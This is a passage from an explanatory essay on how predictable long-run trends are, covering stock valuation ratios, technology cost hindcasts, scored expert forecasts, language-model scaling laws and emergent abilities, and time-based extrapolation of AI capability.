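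With so few observations, an unrelated predictor can have a respectable R-squared by chance. Its average R-squared is 1/(n − 1) for n independent observations. Campbell and Shiller's data from 1872 to 2000 contain 12 separate decades, so the average would be about 9%, the same as the R-squared they found for the dividend-price ratio and ten-year price growth. Their results for the CAPE are harder to attribute to chance, because with 11 separate decades an unrelated predictor would reach an R-squared of 40% only about once in 25 attempts, and 30% about once in 12.

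Those odds are still too favourable to the CAPE, because they ignore a bias. A rise in share prices both raises returns and lowers the dividend-price ratio, which makes the estimated link between the ratio and later returns too strong. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, derived the size of the bias and found that it is worse with overlapping returns than with separate ones, even though overlapping returns provide more data points. In one of their simulations, with 25 years of monthly data and no predictability, the five-year R-squared averaged 29.6%. With 100 years of data, the average fell to 7.3%.

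### Replies and recent tests

Cochrane defends the view that returns are predictable by pointing to how hard dividend growth is to predict. Valuation ratios vary a great deal, and if they don't predict returns, they must predict dividend growth. A fair simulation of unpredictable returns therefore has to make dividend growth predictable. In about 22% of Cochrane's simulated histories, the one-year link between the dividend-price ratio and returns was at least as strong as in the real data, so that test gives only weak evidence that returns are predictable. But dividend growth was as unpredictable as in the real data in only 1–2% of the histories. This second share depends on how persistent the ratio is, and rises to about 6% if the ratio's annual autocorrelation is 0.99. Erik Hjalmarsson and Tamás Kiss later criticised this use of dividends, and Cochrane replied in *The Dog and the Straw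 Man* (2021).

Cochrane's defence supports predictability but gives little support to the idea that longer horizons provide better evidence. Cochrane reproduced the finding that five-year regressions are no more informative than one-year regressions. If returns were unpredictable, the chance of an equally strong result would be 22% at one year, 28% at five, 16% at ten and about 5% at twenty. Cochrane's stronger test combines estimates from one-year data, and he says its power has nothing to do with the horizon as such.

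A hindcast, which forecasts a past period using only the data available before it, is a more practical test. Economists usually score it with an out-of-sample R-squared, which compares the forecast's squared errors with those of the historical average return and is negative when the average does better. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, examined 46 predictors of the return on shares above that on safe assets, using data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the 29 newer predictors no longer worked even in the data used to fit them, and half of the rest did poorly in hindcasts. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), whose results end in 2020, also scores the older valuation ratios. For monthly returns, the out-of-sample R-squared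 was −0.12% for the dividend-price ratio and −1.24% for the earnings-price ratio. These tests cover periods of up to a year, so they confirm that the short run is hard to forecast but don't show whether the long run is easier.

A poor hindcast is also weak evidence against a predictor. Cochrane simulated a world in which all the movement in the dividend-price ratio reflected predictable returns, and hindcasts did as badly as the real ones 30–40% of the time. Errors in estimating the relationship from a short record can outweigh a real signal. In Campbell and Thompson's example from the early 1930s, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, but the regression had linked cheap shares to poor returns, so it predicted poor returns. Campbell and Thompson overruled any estimate with the wrong sign and any forecast that shares would return less than safe assets. With these rules, all four valuation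 ratios they tested had an out-of-sample R-squared of at least 2% for annual returns.

Recent results at ten years look much better. Using US data from 1871 to mid-2025, Estrada found a correlation of 0.56 between forecasts based on the CAPE and actual ten-year returns. The correlation was 0.70 when the ratio was in the top or bottom quarter of its historical range and only 0.22 when it was in the middle half. If this is right, valuations are informative mainly when they are extreme. But the test is not a true hindcast, because a forecaster at the time could not have made its first forecasts. They are made after five years of data but use a regression on ten-year returns, none of which would have been known by then.

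*CAPE Ratios and Long-Term Returns* (2026), by Ma, Marshall, Nguyen and Visaltanachoti, reports an out-of-sample R-squared above 50% for ten-year returns. The usual CAPE divides the price of today's companies by the past earnings of the companies that were in the index at the time. The new version calculates a ratio for each current company and averages them by market value. Dino Palazzo of the Federal Reserve Board proposes a different correction. According to The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026), Palazzo attributes the CAPE's false alarms since the 1990s to volatile write-downs and to accounting rules that treat research spending as an immediate cost. Both corrections may be sound, but their designers already knew that the standard ratio had given false alarms. A better test would be to set the formula now and compare its forecasts with future returns.

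The normal level of the ratio is uncertain too. Estrada's figures put the average CAPE at 17.6 between 1871 and 2025, while Econbrowser's *SP500 CAPE at 40* (2026) put it at 40 in February 2026. The dividend-price ratio can shift permanently when companies buy back their own shares instead of paying dividends. Campbell and Shiller accepted in 2001 that no purely statistical method could show whether the old range still applied. Forecasts based on valuations depend on judging whether it does, because they will repeat the same false warning every year if the ratio never returns to its old average.

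### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

In both the stock market and AI, short-run surprises partly cancel over time, as in the random-walk model, so average growth over ten years can be easier to predict than next year's growth if the drift is stable enough. The tendency of valuation ratios to return to normal also makes the stock market more predictable, but it has no established counterpart in AI.

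Rangvid (2017), in *What rate of return can we expect over the next decade?*, divides stock returns into parts that make the difference clear:

return = dividend yield + growth in fundamentals + change in the valuation ratio

If the dividend yield is 2%, dividends grow by 2% a year and the valuation ratio shrinks by 4% a year, the return is zero. Valuation forecasts get their distinctive information from the change in the ratio. Extrapolating AI trends is more like forecasting dividend growth, which Rangvid does much as someone forecasting AI would, by assuming that the average growth of the past 20 years will continue.

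The two methods can therefore give opposite forecasts after similar histories. A valuation forecast predicts slow growth or a fall after share prices have risen much faster than earnings, while extrapolation predicts that AI capability will keep rising fast after it has risen fast. A valuation-style forecast of AI would need a normal level of capability relative to something else, such as the computing power used in training, and evidence that capability returns to that level after moving away from it. A slowdown to the growth rate seen before 2024 would not show such a return, because the capability already gained would remain.

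An AI index is also more like a company's dividends than its share price, since it measures performance directly and not what investors will pay for it. In Campbell and Shiller's data, dividends do not become more predictable over longer horizons. The dividend-price ratio explained 13% of the variation in dividend growth over one year and 1% over ten. Part of the one-year figure comes from timing, because investors setting the January price already know most of the previous year's dividends and can anticipate some of the next year's. But the same is often true of AI, where developers and testers may know about models that will be released in the coming months but much less about models ten years away.

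Short-run share prices are also hard to predict because investors act on their predictions. If investors knew that prices would rise next month, they would buy now and the rise would happen at once. Trading cannot remove a predictable improvement in AI. Next year's AI index could therefore be fairly easy to forecast even though next year's stock return is not, which weakens the analogy over short horizons as well as long ones.

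Share valuations don't provide an easy way to forecast technology either. Campbell and Shiller found that the CAPE had virtually no ability to predict US productivity growth over the following ten years, even though investors often justify high prices by expecting faster productivity growth.

The shortage of independent periods is far worse for AI. METR task length has one of the longer records among current measures of general AI capability, but its data begin with models from 2019. They cover less than eight years up to December 2026, compared with 154 years for Estrada's stock-market data.

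| Length of period | Separate periods in AI data from 2019 | Separate periods in US stock data from 1871 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 154 |
| 2 years | 3 | 77 |
| 3 years | 2 | 51 |
| 5 years | 1 | 30 |
| 10 years | 0 | 15 |

With two separate three-year periods, a straight line always passes through both points, so R-squared is 100% for any predictor. With three two-year periods, an unrelated predictor would have an average R-squared of 50%. Starting a new five-year period every month from February 2019 would give 35 periods, but all of them would include the 26 months from December 2021 to February 2024. If progress in those months was unusual, all 35 periods would be unusual in the same way. Adding more benchmarks would not remove a shock that affected all of them.

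It takes less data to show that AI capability is growing than to show that valuations predict stock returns, because AI's growth is large compared with its year-to-year noise. But the AI record is still shorter than a decade, so evidence on how often the underlying growth rate changes has to come from technologies with longer histories.

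## How forecasts of other technologies fared

Some technologies have cost records that span decades, long enough to check forecasts made 10 or 20 years ahead. Some researchers apply a fixed rule to old cost data and compare the resulting forecasts with later costs. Others collect old published predictions and judge which came true. The first method gives clearer evidence about how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon, because researchers can use the same rule to forecast the same quantity one year ahead and 20 years ahead.

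### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, a collection of cost and price series from earlier publications. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. Nearly three-quarters of these come from the chemical industry. The rest include computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity.

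| | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Drift divided by yearly noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 2.1 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 1.0 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 0.7 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | 0.3 |

Technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs, roughly in proportion, so faster progress did not make a trend much easier to forecast.

For each technology and each past year, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and projected that average forward. This gave 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each based on six years of data. To compare technologies that improve at different speeds, they divided each error by the technology's recent yearly noise.

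The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the random-walk formula predicts. When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the formula gives a typical error nine times as large at 20 years as at one year. The expected fall in cost is twenty times as large, so its ratio to the typical error roughly doubles. For these technologies, the long-run trend was easier to forecast relative to its size but much harder in absolute terms.

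The squared errors were, however, about twice as large as the simple random walk implies. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's surprise repeat in the next:

change in log cost = drift + this year's surprise + θ × last year's surprise

Setting θ to 0.63 matched the forecast errors well at almost every horizon. At that value, the typical error grows twelvefold between one-year and twenty-year forecasts, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by about two-thirds instead of doubling. Some of the carry-over may come from the data, because yearly figures are often averages over the year, and averaging alone can make successive changes look related.

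Farmer and Lafond set θ to 0.63 because that value fitted the forecast errors. Their estimates of θ directly from the cost series averaged only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. The higher value may therefore also compensate for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift. They acknowledge that they could not establish whether the model is correctly specified.

With θ at 0.63, a single Student distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has more extreme values, described the errors for all 53 technologies after adjustment for noise and forecast horizon. When the model itself was used to generate simulated datasets, 16–21% of them deviated from this distribution at least as much as the real data did. Costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted at the longest horizons, but the bias was not statistically significant at horizons up to 11 years.

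The 53 technologies include products as different as beer and solar modules. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. For contrast, Farmer and Lafond mention coal, which is not one of the 53. Its price moved within a factor of about three over 150 years and showed no long-term trend.

### How much trend breaks matter

Farmer and Lafond found clear trend breaks in their data. They did not model these breaks, but the forecasts that missed them are among the 6,391 forecasts tested, so the measured errors include the breaks' effect. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

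Their test of longer records supports this. Forecasts improved steadily as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, whereas old data would have been misleading if the drift wandered a great deal. In the model with a wandering drift, a best record length of at least 16 years means that the drift's yearly variation is at most about 0.11 times the yearly noise. That is well below 0.55 times, the level under which a ten-year forecast has a better signal-to-noise ratio than a one-year forecast. The estimate is rough, since fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test records longer than 16 years.

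The choice of technologies probably makes trends look more stable than they are. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each full record, including the years they then forecast. A technology that improved for a decade and then became more expensive was more likely to fail their test and be excluded, though a forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude it. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with random halves of the 53, but this does not correct for the technologies that were already missing.

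### Forecasting from time or from production

Costs may fall because producers gain experience, in which case time is only a stand-in for production. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time for 51 of the 53 technologies.

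The two methods were almost equally accurate. Forecasts from production did slightly better at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. They also had an advantage real forecasters lack, because Lafond and colleagues assumed that future production was known.

Solar modules show why the results are so close. Cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, and the price fell by about 23% with each doubling, or about 11% a year. As long as production grows at a steady rate, forecasting the price from cumulative production gives the same result as forecasting it from time. Cumulative production also grows more smoothly than yearly production, because one unusual year changes the total only a little. When yearly production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of the cumulative total varies only about a fifth as much as that of yearly production.

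If solar production slowed and took twice as long to double, Wright's law would predict a price fall of about 6% a year, while the time trend would still predict 11%. A long, steady trend can therefore depend on an input that has itself grown steadily, and the trend alone can't show what will happen when that growth ends. Lafond and colleagues caution that production may not cause the fall in costs, since cheaper products also sell more. They also warn that their sample is strongly biased, because the data come from published examples of experience curves.

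### Scoring predictions made by people

Experts can be persistently wrong even when they forecast a continuous quantity. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. But most published long-range predictions are about milestones, and researchers have to decide afterwards whether each one happened.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored forecasts of 100 innovations that a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau et al., 2013) scored technology forecasts from many sources. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used the same method on forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, including some about population, the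 economy and the environment. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020.

| | Forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Eight judges rated it, on average, as good and fulfilled by 2000 | 33 years: about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | The event came within 30% of the horizon either side of the forecast date | Up to 10 years: 38–39%; 11 years or more: 14% |
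| Mullins | 435 | As for Fye and colleagues, or within the forecaster's own range | 10 years: 34%; 11–20 years: 33%; over 20 years: 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 20–30 years: 76% |

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell at longer horizons, whereas a separate study by Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, found no difference. Mullins had only 47 forecasts at exactly ten years, so the true hit rate at that horizon could be from about 20% to 50%. But the two studies also disagree about forecasts beyond ten years, with hit rates of 14% in one and 33–36% in the other. The choice of documents seems to matter more than the horizon.

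The margin of error allowed for a hit also grows with the horizon, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine years for a 30-year one. Mullins' equal hit rates across horizons therefore suggest that date errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. Even forecasts that extrapolate a steady cost trend would often miss. If a trend's yearly noise is as large as its average yearly change, as is roughly true for many of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, a forecast based on five yearly changes would hit about 22% of the time at one year, 42% at ten and 45% at twenty. So Mullins' hit rates of about a third are not clearly worse than simple extrapolation would achieve.

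Kott and Perconti's much higher figure reflects an easier test. Their ten judges, all senior scientists working for the US Army, counted a technology as a success if it arrived at any time before the deadline, so a forecast of "by 2020" would be correct even if the technology arrived in 2005. The judges also had to guess what some vague predictions meant. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that the forecasters failed to predict, which could still surprise an army, and they consider this a more serious limitation than the judges' subjectivity.

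Vague wording affected the other studies too. Albright's judges disagreed most about predictions such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Of Mullins' 435 forecasts, 41% needed at least moderate interpretation. A 1964 document predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins' team excluded more than 300 other forecasts from the hit rates because it could not verify them in the time available.

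Muehlhauser (2016) concludes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They gave odds of up to five to one in favour to a second list of innovations, which they described as less likely than the first 100. This implies that they thought each of the first 100 had a chance above 83%, but only about 45% came true. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of older American predictions had come true or were coming true, and that experts did little better than anyone else.

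Mullins found a hit rate of 48% for forecasts based on quantitative trends and 16% for those based on expert opinion, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 document. Fye and colleagues' more informative results show that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when it would happen.

None of these hit rates measures skill, because the studies lack a convincing simple rule to compare the forecasts against. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists this as one of seven reasons why past forecasting exercises teach so little. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and few had much incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins' study to get a better answer, but found its results hard to learn from too.

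### Long-range forecasts in world politics

Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasting avoids several of these problems. The project he reported in 2005 gave experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare their forecasts with random guesses. Forecasts of mostly three to five years were less accurate than forecasts of one to two years. People often cite this as evidence that experts do no better than chance after five years, and Muehlhauser had expected a larger decline from that description.

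Many of the project's longer forecasts can now be checked. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed judgements from 1988 and 1997 about the probability that an event would happen within 5, 10 or 25 years. It tested the view that predictability usually declines with the horizon, but faster for some subjects than others. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

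A hit rate would mean little for questions like these. Borders rarely move, so someone who always answers "no change" will usually be right, even 25 years ahead. Comparing specialists with generalists on the same questions is more informative because both groups benefit equally from the easy ones.

### How far the results apply to AI

Farmer and Lafond made forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from slightly fewer years of data than are available for AI capabilities. A short record is therefore not enough reason to reject a long-range AI trend, although the forecast would be imprecise. For a technology whose random variation each year is as large as its average yearly improvement, the standard deviation of the forecast error after 20 years is at least half the expected improvement.

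Unit cost is a single continuous quantity, and a watt of solar capacity or a tonne of aluminium means much the same in every year, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Even some of the cost series have this problem, since a television today is far better than an early one. Farmer and Lafond expect that more consistent units would improve their forecasts. The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance would be more comparable to their data than a capability index.

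The hindcasts also suffer from selection bias, because a technology has a long cost record only if people kept making it. Kahn and Wiener's list included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives, which never became established products and so could not appear in such a database. The hindcasts therefore show only how predictable progress is in technologies that lasted and improved. That may be a fair comparison for AI as a whole, which is already in wide use, but not for a particular capability that no system yet has.

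Computing has a better forecasting record than most fields. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in the other fields. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were 87% accurate for information technologies and 65% accurate for physical ones, and Fye and colleagues also found better forecasts for computers and robots. Albright attributes computing's better record to trends that forecasters could follow, since computing power was already rising and its cost already falling in 1967. Some of the successful predictions, such as "pervasive business use of computers," were also very broad and could come true in many ways, unlike a prediction that AI will prove a named theorem.

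## Predicting model performance from training compute

Experiments with language models let researchers compare broad and specific forecasts made over the same distance, which the record of other technologies rarely allows. Researchers train a series of small models, predict how a much larger one will perform, and then train the larger one. The distance of the forecast is the ratio between the large and small models' training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Because no dates are involved, a difference in accuracy between forecasts of broad and narrow measures of the same model can't come from the forecast horizon.

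### How a scaling law works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Loss is a broad measure because it averages many small predictions about every subject in the text.

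A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the scale of training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that remains however large the model and its data become. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from completed training runs. Compute C is about 6 × N × D. If developers divide it between parameters and data so as to minimise loss, the two shrinking terms stay in a fixed proportion, and the formula needs only one variable:

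L = E + a/C^b, where b = αβ/(α + β)

Suppose three training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19 (these numbers are invented).

1. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, which is 70% as much.
2. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase should achieve 70% of the previous reduction. The next three reductions are 0.147, 0.103 and 0.072.
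3. The predicted loss at 100,000 units, 1,000 times the largest run, is 2.19 − 0.32 = 1.87. The reductions would eventually bring the loss down to a floor of 1.70.

If the third run had reached a loss of 2.20 instead of 2.19, the same steps would give a forecast of 1.92. An error of 0.01 in one measurement therefore changes the forecast by 0.05, so even forecasts of loss become less accurate in absolute terms the further they extrapolate.

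Real fits use many more runs, and those runs need well-chosen training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately. Small models require trying many combinations because few work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

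### GPT-4's loss and its abilities

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The company made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and reports that it was highly accurate.

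OpenAI also predicted a more practical measure, how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate, using models with up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI didn't publish error figures, so outsiders can't compare the accuracy of these forecasts with that of the loss forecast.

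These were still forecasts of group averages. On individual problems, larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. On Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, performance had declined across several earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating it would have predicted the wrong direction.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, had already described this combination of predictable loss and surprising abilities. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered three-digit addition problems correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. The paper compares general performance to seasonal weather averages, which are more predictable than the weather on individual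 days, and specific abilities to those individual days.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper lists dozens of examples and argues that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them. In one example, a forecaster might have wrongly expected failure to continue. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about eight times the compute and no major change in design.

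Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. A rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide steady improvement. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers scored addition by how much of the answer was correct, performance improved gradually with model size.

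The arithmetic is simple. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ when mistakes are independent. Suppose the error rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Relative compute | Success per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 50-step task | Average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
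| 1 | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.01% | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 88% | 60% | 28% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 94% | 78% | 53% | 75% |

Success per step rises smoothly, at a slowing rate. Success on the 50-step task stays near zero while compute grows a hundredfold, then climbs to more than half over the next thousandfold increase. A forecaster could predict that climb from success per step, but would have almost nothing to extrapolate from final answers alone. At 80% success per step, a model completes the 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts. OpenAI's method for HumanEval has the same limit, since it works only for problems that every small model solves at least once.

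Applying the formula to GPT-3's additions removes only part of the jump. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, the 13-billion-parameter model's 8% accuracy on whole answers implies that it got 43% of digits right, and the largest model's 80% implies 93%. The smallest models got less than 22% of digits right. Between the 13-billion-parameter model and the largest, accuracy per digit roughly doubled, while accuracy on whole answers rose tenfold.

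In practice, however, mistakes are not independent. A model that checks its work can recover from an error, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. But a model may also fail every time because it lacks one essential skill, however well it does on the other steps.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the scoring argument and considered it incomplete at best, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only chooses between given answers. They found that loss on six tasks improved before accuracy did, but they could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous scores on two large multiple-choice benchmarks, and performance still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a threshold. *Understanding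 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, and inside models during a single training run.

### Predicting results on individual tasks

A high R-squared for task predictions can mean very little if the predictor has already seen similar results. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of varied tasks. They covered 51 models from six families and 313 tasks. Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network on some of the results and tested it on others, making the test harder in several ways:

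| Results withheld for testing | R-squared | Typical error, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 95% | 0.05 |
| Some model families on some tasks | 86% | 0.08 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 70% | 0.13 |
| The largest PaLM model | 15% | 0.27 |

In the random test, the network might predict a model's performance on a task when given two examples, with the same model's results for one and three examples in its training data. It could even predict most "emergent" results, with an R-squared of 94%, because the training data often included other models that made the same jump. Filling such gaps can reduce the number of tests needed, but it isn't forecasting.

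Only the PaLM test required prediction beyond the range of the data. The largest PaLM model had nearly twice as many parameters as any model outside its family, whereas the largest GPT-3 model was smaller than some models in the network's training data. The R-squared on the PaLM test was 15%, which means the typical error was only 8% smaller than it would be from guessing PaLM's average score for every task. This result comes from one model and one method, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

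More recent work often predicts task performance from loss instead of directly from compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit the usual formula. On some of the other 28, larger models did worse, or first improved and then declined. Others had too much noise, no trend, or a sudden rise. A sudden rise may still follow a regular curve, so some of these 28 tasks may be predictable by other methods.

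They also found that small changes in the set-up can change the result. On one reading task, the text used to measure loss determined which of two sets of training data looked better. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models had too narrow a range of losses. Forecasters therefore need to check a task's scaling law under the conditions in which they intend to use it.

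Loss is a more reliable guide to ability when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss, even if they differ in size or design. This helps a developer compare two designs but doesn't show which abilities a lower loss will bring. *Small-Scale Experiments* still describes those abilities as hard to know in advance, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls reliable prediction of task performance an unsolved challenge.

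Forecasting is also difficult within a single training run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and statistical methods could predict the rest of a run from its first 20%, using 682 real runs. It measured skill relative to a forecast of no change. For smooth loss curves, the best language model had a skill of 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. For rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts at a task, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail. Reinforcement-learning rewards are both narrower and noisier than loss, so the lower skill on them doesn't isolate the effect of breadth either.

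### How much of the advantage comes from breadth

Loss averages over far more material than a benchmark score does, and unlike a benchmark score, it improves whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the correct token. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating these two differences. The study examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and scored each question separately, so that each prediction was as narrow as possible.

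They began with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On a benchmark of school science questions, this correlated with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. They then divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed answers, and the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

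The wrong answers cause most of this loss of predictability. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to words that are not among the choices. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model chooses the wrong answer. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probability of each wrong answer changes.

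A measure's narrowness alone therefore explains less of the difficulty of forecasting than comparing loss with benchmark scores suggests. The score on a single question can track compute closely if it is continuous and depends only on the correct answer. But a high correlation shows only that the score rises steadily with compute, and a forecast of its level could still be far off.

Averaging over many tasks helps most when the scoring method makes individual results erratic. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite earlier work in which averages over dozens of benchmarks had clearer trends than single tasks. The table of many-step tasks shows one reason. Scores on the three tasks start rising sharply at different levels of compute, so their average rises by between 9 and 19 points with each tenfold increase, even though the 50-step task barely improves at first. This smoothing requires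 tasks of varied difficulty, since an average of fifty 50-step tasks would jump as abruptly as any one of them. Unlike the averaging formula for the random walk, it doesn't depend on random errors cancelling.

None of these studies gives a single figure for how much breadth helps prediction. They show that broad measures are easier to predict, apart from any effect of the forecast horizon, and that some of this advantage comes from continuous scoring, which forecasters can also use for narrow tasks. Milestones usually can't be scored this way, because someone has to decide whether the achievement has happened.

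### Why compute does not give a date

A scaling law predicts the loss a model will reach with a given amount of training compute, but not when that much compute will be used. If the compute used for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about five years. If it only doubles each year, the same increase takes about ten. Someone who forecasts the loss perfectly could therefore still be five years off on the date, because the growth rate depends on investment, chip supply and electricity.

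New training methods are a further source of error. OpenAI's forecast was for a model trained in the same way as the smaller ones. A better method changes the constants in the formula, and a forecaster who has data only from the old runs can't know by how much. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews an attempt to predict GPT-4 from outside OpenAI, and describes the neglect of such advances as the attempt's biggest limitation. One of these advances was GPT-4's ability to take images as input.

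Methods applied after the main training run make performance harder to predict from training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can differ greatly in reasoning and following instructions. It therefore tries to estimate the performance developers can expect to reach with a given amount of initial training, rather than the average performance. This estimate is more useful for planning, but it is based on methods developers have already tried. A new method that makes much better use of the same initial training could raise performance above the estimate.

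## Extrapolating AI capability trends over time

Scaling laws don't give dates. The simplest way to get them is to plot past results against the models' release dates, fit a line and extend it. This takes no judgement about how hard the remaining problems are, but forecasters still have to choose the measure, the starting year and the shape of the line. The aggregate measures they most often extend are the ECI and METR task length. Growth in both sped up in 2024, so forecasts that span that year are the best available test of the method.

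### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

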